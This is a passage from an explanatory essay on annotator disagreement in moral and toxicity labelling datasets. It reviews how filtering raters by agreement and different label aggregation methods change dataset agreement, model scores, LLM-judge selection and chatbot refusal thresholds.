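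The study's main weakness is that nobody knows for certain who was careless. Raters were marked as careless based on quality checks that combined attention tests, data such as timing, and the labels themselves. If the checks counted repeating one answer as a sign of carelessness, it isn't surprising that the most recognisable careless raters repeat one answer. The checks may also have caught some attentive people, whose labels would resemble everyone else's. Careless raters who passed the checks would count as genuine in all the comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have been marked incorrectly.

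They considered 22 datasets and could use only these two. Most of the others did not mark careless raters, no longer had the removed labels, or had excluded just one person. For example, the labels from the confessed spammers in *Phrase Detectives* are no longer available. Only DICES is close to the moral judgments at issue here, so we don't know whether the 5% limit would hold for other moral datasets.

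The study also can't show why the wrongly removed raters disagreed. The loss of variety shows that filters remove unusual labels, but some of those labels may come from people who misread the scale. Fleisig and colleagues suggest finding more of the careless raters by adding evidence that doesn't rely on disagreement, such as how long people take and whether they answer unambiguous test questions correctly.

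### Filtering by agreement in current studies

Researchers still exclude people for disagreeing, as Hakimi and colleagues did with the rater who had passed the attention checks. The average kappa of 0.13 behind that decision came from only 50 comments. If about a quarter of them were negative, the kappa between two raters would have a standard error of about 0.18. An average over several raters is more precise, but it's still a rough basis for judging someone's work to be bad.

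One of the raters they kept labelled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the other five did so for 18% to 33%. On comments rallying support for the AfD, a right-wing party, the same rater's rate was 6%, within the others' range of 2% to 8%. The researchers conclude that this rater was stricter only about particular topics. Breaking down the excluded rater's labels by topic might also have shown a pattern, although 50 comments are too few to do this reliably.

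Hakimi and colleagues checked the final labels by having an independent expert label 120 comments without seeing the panel's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 96% of the comments where the panel had been unanimous and 72% of those where it had split. This supports the work of the raters who stayed, but it doesn't show whether the excluded rater was careless.

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, used agreement more directly to screen workers. Eight Mechanical Turk workers labelled each Reddit comment as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. In the best test run, 79.8% of labels matched the majority for the comment, but the first two large batches reached only 74.6% and 71.0%. The researchers found that a few busy workers were labelling at random or by a fixed rule, without reading. They flagged everyone who matched the majority of the other workers less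 than 25% of the time, and had other people redo the flagged workers' comments. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%.

The 25% threshold doesn't fit the problem very well, because a worker who picks one of three labels at random matches the majority about a third of the time. It mainly excludes people who do worse than chance, such as someone who always clicks "pro-Brexit". Rizoiu and colleagues later accepted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time, which would exclude most random clickers. But 78% of the comments in the final dataset are labeled "neither", so someone who always clicked "neither" would easily pass both tests.

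The rise in agreement also doesn't show that the removed workers were careless. Agreement here means matching the majority, and the researchers removed the people who matched it least. Replacing them with more typical workers would nearly always raise agreement, whether the removed workers had been careless, confused or sincere. In the running example, 85% of all labels match the majority. Removing the three dissenters raises this to 100%, even though everyone read every answer. Krippendorff's alpha also rises, from about 0.52 to 1, so a different agreement statistic wouldn't reveal the problem.

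Rizoiu and colleagues were probably right that most of the workers they removed were careless, because they had inspected the labels and found people who weren't reading. Their task also left less room for differences in values, since it asked what a comment expressed, not what the worker thought of Brexit. The inspection is good evidence of carelessness, and the higher agreement after the removals adds almost nothing to it.

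They also discarded every comment on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, because they considered these comments ambiguous. This raised agreement across the dataset from 74.0% to 80.4%. The same step in a moral dataset would remove the most evenly divided questions and give the impression that people mostly agree.

Filtering by agreement is easier to defend when facts outside the panel determine the answer. For *PhyGround* (2026), Lin, Akbari and colleagues had 459 people judge whether computer-generated videos obeyed physical laws, for example whether a liquid vanished in mid-pour. One of their quality checks was agreement with other raters. After filtering, they split the ratings in half and found that both halves ranked the video generators in nearly the same order. This shows that the ratings are repeatable, though filtering by agreement could help make ratings repeatable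 on any subject. Anyone who doubts the physics ratings can watch a video again and see whether the liquid vanished, but a disputed moral verdict can't be checked that way.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whom a filter removes, researchers need to know who was careless without looking at anyone's labels. They could recruit about 500 people to judge moral cases in a supervised room and pay 100 of them, chosen at random, to finish quickly without reading while making their work look plausible. They would pay the other 400 to read carefully, and use factual questions about each case to confirm that they had.

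The 400 careful readers would then help separate the other sources of disagreement:

- They would judge the same cases in three sessions, a week apart, with some cases appearing twice in a session. Differences within a session would reveal wavering, and lasting differences between sessions would reveal a change of mind.
- Before the last session, a random half would receive clearer instructions and cases with the missing facts filled in. If they then disagreed less than the other half, the original disagreement was partly due to misreading or ambiguity.
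- They would give reasons for some verdicts without seeing anyone else's, so that nobody would feel pressure to join the majority.
- On another day, they would answer questions about their general moral and religious beliefs. If these answers predicted their verdicts on disputed cases, that would be evidence of a difference in values.

A careful reader would count as a dissenter if they kept their minority verdicts through the repeats and clarifications, and if those verdicts fitted their stated reasons. The researchers would fix this definition in advance, then run MACE, CrowdTruth and the kappa filter on the labels from the first session, as an ordinary project would. They would mainly compare how often each filter removed dissenters with how often it removed other careful readers. With about 75 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between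 removal rates of 20% and 5%.

People who are paid to be careless may not behave like crowdworkers who are careless by choice. The researchers could partly check this by comparing the paid group's labels with those of the marked raters in DICES, for instance to see whether a similar share of each group repe 	ts one answer. They should also run the experiment on several kinds of moral question, since clarification may resolve most disagreements about rudeness but few about euthanasia. If a filter removed most of the careless group and removed dissenters no more often than other careful readers, its users could defend it without pointing to the rise in agreement. If it removed dissenters several times as often as other careful readers, its users would have to show that the gain in quality was worth the loss of those views.

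## What the choice of aggregation changes in models and evaluations

A filter that removes dissenters might still do no harm in practice, because the remaining labels could train much the same model and rank competing models in the same order. Researchers can test this by combining the same raw labels in several ways and comparing the resulting models and rankings.

### One model, four scores

In the running example, a model that always gives the majority verdict classifies 30 answers as unacceptable and 10 as acceptable. These 40 verdicts are the same in every row of this table, and only the labels they have to match differ.

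| What the model has to match | Score |
|---|---|
| The majority label of all ten raters | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| The majority label of three raters, drawn at random for each answer | About 91% on average |
| Every individual label | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Every individual label, after removing the three dissenters | 280 of 280 (100%) |

No model that gives one verdict per answer can score above 85%, however well it is trained. Removing the dissenting raters raises that limit to 100%. A researcher who filters raters by agreement would see this model's score rise by 15 percentage points, although the model hasn't changed.

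A model's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. In the running example, two raters give the same label 77% of the time on average, but the model matches 85% of the labels because it always chooses the more popular one, while a randomly chosen rater is sometimes in the minority.

The choice of labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A agrees with the majority on every disputed question but gets four clear questions wrong, while model B gets every clear question right but agrees with the dissenters on five disputed ones. Majority labels rank A higher, with four errors to B's five, but labels that accept either answer on disputed questions rank B higher, with no errors to A's four.

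| Model | Majority labels | Individual labels | Individual labels without the dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| B | 87.5% | 80% | 87.5% |

A model loses all ten matches when it gets a clear answer wrong. It loses only four when it gives the dissenters' answer, because it matches three raters instead of seven. Scoring against majority labels counts both errors equally, so A ranks higher, even though all ten raters would reject A's mistakes. With individual labels, B ranks higher until someone removes the dissenters. The same reversal would occur with 4,000 answers in the same proportions, so a bigger test set wouldn't prevent it.

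### Scoring against stable opinions

On real data, a model can score much lower when it is compared with individual raters' opinions instead of a single combined label. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that estimates how consistent raters are with themselves, uses this to separate their stable opinions from noise, and compares each prediction with each rater's stable opinion. On a task about toxic comments, the method lowered a performance score from 0.95 to 0.73.

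This score is the ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic example as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Separating out the noise makes the comparison fairer to the model. If raters in the running example departed from their settled opinion on a disputed answer 10% of the time, they would give the same label twice 82% of the time, which is close to the estimated rate for the controversial kidney choices. A model that gives the majority answer would match 83% of the raw labels but 85% of the settled opinions. Like other tests of self-consistency, this method needs a separate check for raters who always click the same button.

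Gordon and colleagues conclude that ordinary metrics "dramatically overstate" how well many such systems perform. That criticism is fair if a system is meant to satisfy its individual users, but the higher score is the appropriate measure if the system is meant to reproduce a majority decision.

The lower score also can't be due entirely to the model's errors. In the running example, even a model that predicted the exact share of raters who objected to each answer would have an AUC of 0.89 against the individual labels. A model that predicted only the majority label, without distinguishing clear from disputed objections, would get 0.81. Both would score 1 against the majority labels. The study is from 2021, and newer models may do better on the same comments, but rater disagreement would still limit their scores unless they predicted each rater's labels separately.

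### Choosing an AI judge

Many developers now use one language model to rate another's answers. Before relying on the rating model, they usually check how well it agrees with human raters, and the measured agreement depends on how they combine the human labels.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a single rater finds more than one rating reasonable, perhaps because the instructions are vague or the item lacks context. A 7–3 split can hide these cases. Most studies force raters to choose one rating anyway, but Guerdan and colleagues prefer to ask for a *response set*, meaning every rating that the rater considers reasonable.

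Two panels show what forced choices leave out. On the firm panel, seven raters think only "unacceptable" is reasonable and three think only "acceptable" is. On the torn panel, four think only "unacceptable" is reasonable and six could accept either label. When forced to choose, those six divide evenly between the labels, so both panels vote 7–3 for "unacceptable". The table shows four ways to combine their ratings; the third uses a 50% cutoff.

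| What raters give | How the researcher combines it | Firm panel | Torn panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | The most common rating | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| One rating | The share for each rating | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |
| All reasonable ratings | Every rating that enough people included | Unacceptable | Both |
| All reasonable ratings | The share who included each rating | 70% and 30% | 100% and 60% |

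A developer might want to block any answer that at least 80% of people could reasonably call unacceptable. That rule would block the answer on the torn panel but not on the firm one, and a developer who saw only the forced choices couldn't tell which panel had made them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task tells raters what to do when several ratings seem reasonable, for example by offering a "maybe" option for those cases.

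Each kind of combined label needs its own measure of agreement. For the most common rating, Guerdan and colleagues tested the hit rate (the share of items on which judge and humans choose the same label), Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa, and Krippendorff's alpha. For shares of forced choices, they used measures of distance between distributions, including the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(human, judge) = Σ_k h_k ln(h_k/j_k)

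Here h_k is the share of humans who chose rating k, and j_k is the judge's share. The measures tested for response sets were coverage, which uses the lists of accepted ratings, and the mean squared difference between the shares who included each rating.

They applied these measures to 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. Each language model rated every item ten times under each set of instructions. For each agreement measure, the researchers picked the judge that scored best, then checked how well it decided which texts to block and estimated how common a property was.

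The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine language models, reports that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity and Mistral Small ranked seventh when the researchers compared forced choices. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

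Other tasks showed smaller effects or none. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, selecting a judge by Cohen's kappa gave the same result as selecting one by its bias in estimating how common a property was. On the fluency of summaries, selecting by KL divergence with the human and judge shares swapped led to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least biased. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

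The version of KL divergence above heavily penalises a judge for giving almost no probability to a rating many people chose. If humans split 70/30 and the judge splits 99/1, this version gives 0.78, while swapping the two distributions gives 0.31. The version above was the best of the forced-choice measures.

The study's main weakness is that it had no human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues constructed them from the forced choices using β, the probability that someone who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. If "unacceptable" is the positive rating, β is 0 for the firm panel and 1 for the torn one. They estimated β for the language models, where it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on fluency, and tried values from the models' range for the humans. They used the same β for every item in a task, although people presumably find two ratings reasonable more often on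 disputed items than on clear ones.

This set-up also helps explain why the response-set measure did best. Its best version used the same β that had generated the human response sets. A more realistic version, which estimated the link between the two kinds of rating from only 100 items, did almost as well. The gap between it and the best forced-choice measure was small until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The study is good evidence that relying on forced choices can lead to picking the wrong judge, but how much worse that judge would be on a real moral dataset depends on how many people would accept either label.

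Developers could find that out fairly cheaply by asking raters both questions about 100 disputed items. The answers would also help interpret a 7–3 split, since dissenters with firm views would accept only one label, while torn raters would accept both. A rater who accepts every label without reading would also look torn, so the set should include some clear cases.

### Training on the same labels in different ways

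The evidence that the choice of aggregation method matters is weaker for training. In the largest comparison, Belay and colleagues grouped raters by agreement and tested a model trained on majority labels against three alternatives: an ensemble with a separate model for each group, a multi-label model with an independent output for each group, and a multitask model with a separate final layer for each group.

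Average scores across 12 sentiment datasets strongly favour the alternatives to majority voting. But on six of those datasets, one of the models seems to have failed to train, as the majority-vote model did on the Gab posts. It was the majority-vote model on four datasets, the ensemble on one and the multitask model on another. The results are very different without those six datasets.

| Method | Average macro F1, all 12 sentiment datasets | The six where no method failed |
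|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Ensemble | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Multi-label | 55.1 | 46.0 |
| Multitask | 54.1 | 47.2 |

One of the four failures may be a misprint, because the majority-vote score for Yorùbá is 21.9 in one table and 51.9 in another. With Yorùbá included at the higher score, all four averages fall between 49.6 and 51.1, so majority vote did about as well as the alternatives on sentiment when training worked.

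On 13 hate speech datasets, the multitask model averaged 73.9, compared with 61.2 for majority vote. Without the two datasets on which the majority-vote model seems to have failed, the multitask model's lead shrinks from about 13 points to 6. All these scores are computed against majority labels, so they don't show which method best predicts the minority's views.

Other results are mixed too. Ivey and colleagues found that the method made a difference for politeness but not a significant one for offensiveness. Ren and colleagues' most detailed model was much better at predicting individual raters but worse at predicting the combined label. A method can therefore look better or worse depending on whether the researcher tests it on individual raters or on the combined label.

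Majority vote also distorts a model's predictions less when each item has few raters. When a random three of the ten raters label each disputed answer in the running example, the dissenters form the majority 18% of the time. A model that sees many similar answers would learn to give "unacceptable" a probability of 82%, when the true share is 70%. If it trained on the majority label of all ten raters, it would learn a probability of 100%.

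### When the choice matters

The choice of aggregation method hardly matters for clear items, because every sensible method gives them the same label. It also matters little when raters apply a detailed written rule. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a model that gives each post a single label could match at most roughly 94% to 97% of the labels given under detailed guidelines, but only about 75% to 85% of the labels that recorded raters' own opinions. The exact maximum depends on whether the disagreement is concentrated on a few posts or spread evenly over all posts.

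On disputed items, the choice between majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE may also make no difference. All three give the same 40 labels in the running example, so a model would get the same score against any of them. The important choice there is whether to use one label per answer or keep the split among raters.

Rankings are most likely to change with the aggregation method when two systems have similar scores but make different kinds of mistakes, as models A and B do. If model A had got 20 clear answers wrong, it would have lost to B under every method. Anyone who has kept the individual labels can easily rank the systems both ways. If the order changes, they should say which kind of mistake they care about before calling one system better.

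The choice also matters for headline figures about safety. If the 40 answers in the running example all came from one chatbot, its developer could report any of these failure rates:

| Definition of the failure rate | All ten raters | Without the dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a majority calls unacceptable | 75% | 75% |
| Average share of raters who object to an answer | 60% | 75% |
| Answers that every rater calls unacceptable | 25% | 75% |

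Excluding the dissenters makes the three definitions give matching figures, so the result looks more certain than it is. The highest figure is three times the lowest when the dissenters are included, so a reported figure means little unless the developer explains how they calculated it.

Refusal thresholds depend most directly on how raters split. Suppose the 40 answers respond to 40 different requests, and a chatbot refuses a request when a model predicts that at least 60% of people would object to the answer. The chatbot refuses 30 requests whether the model was trained on the label shares or the majority labels. If the developer raises the threshold to 80%, the chatbot using the model trained on shares answers the 20 disputed requests and refuses only 10. It still refuses all 30 if the model was trained on majority labels, or on the majority votes of three raters, because the three-rater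 model predicts that 82% of people would object in the disputed cases.
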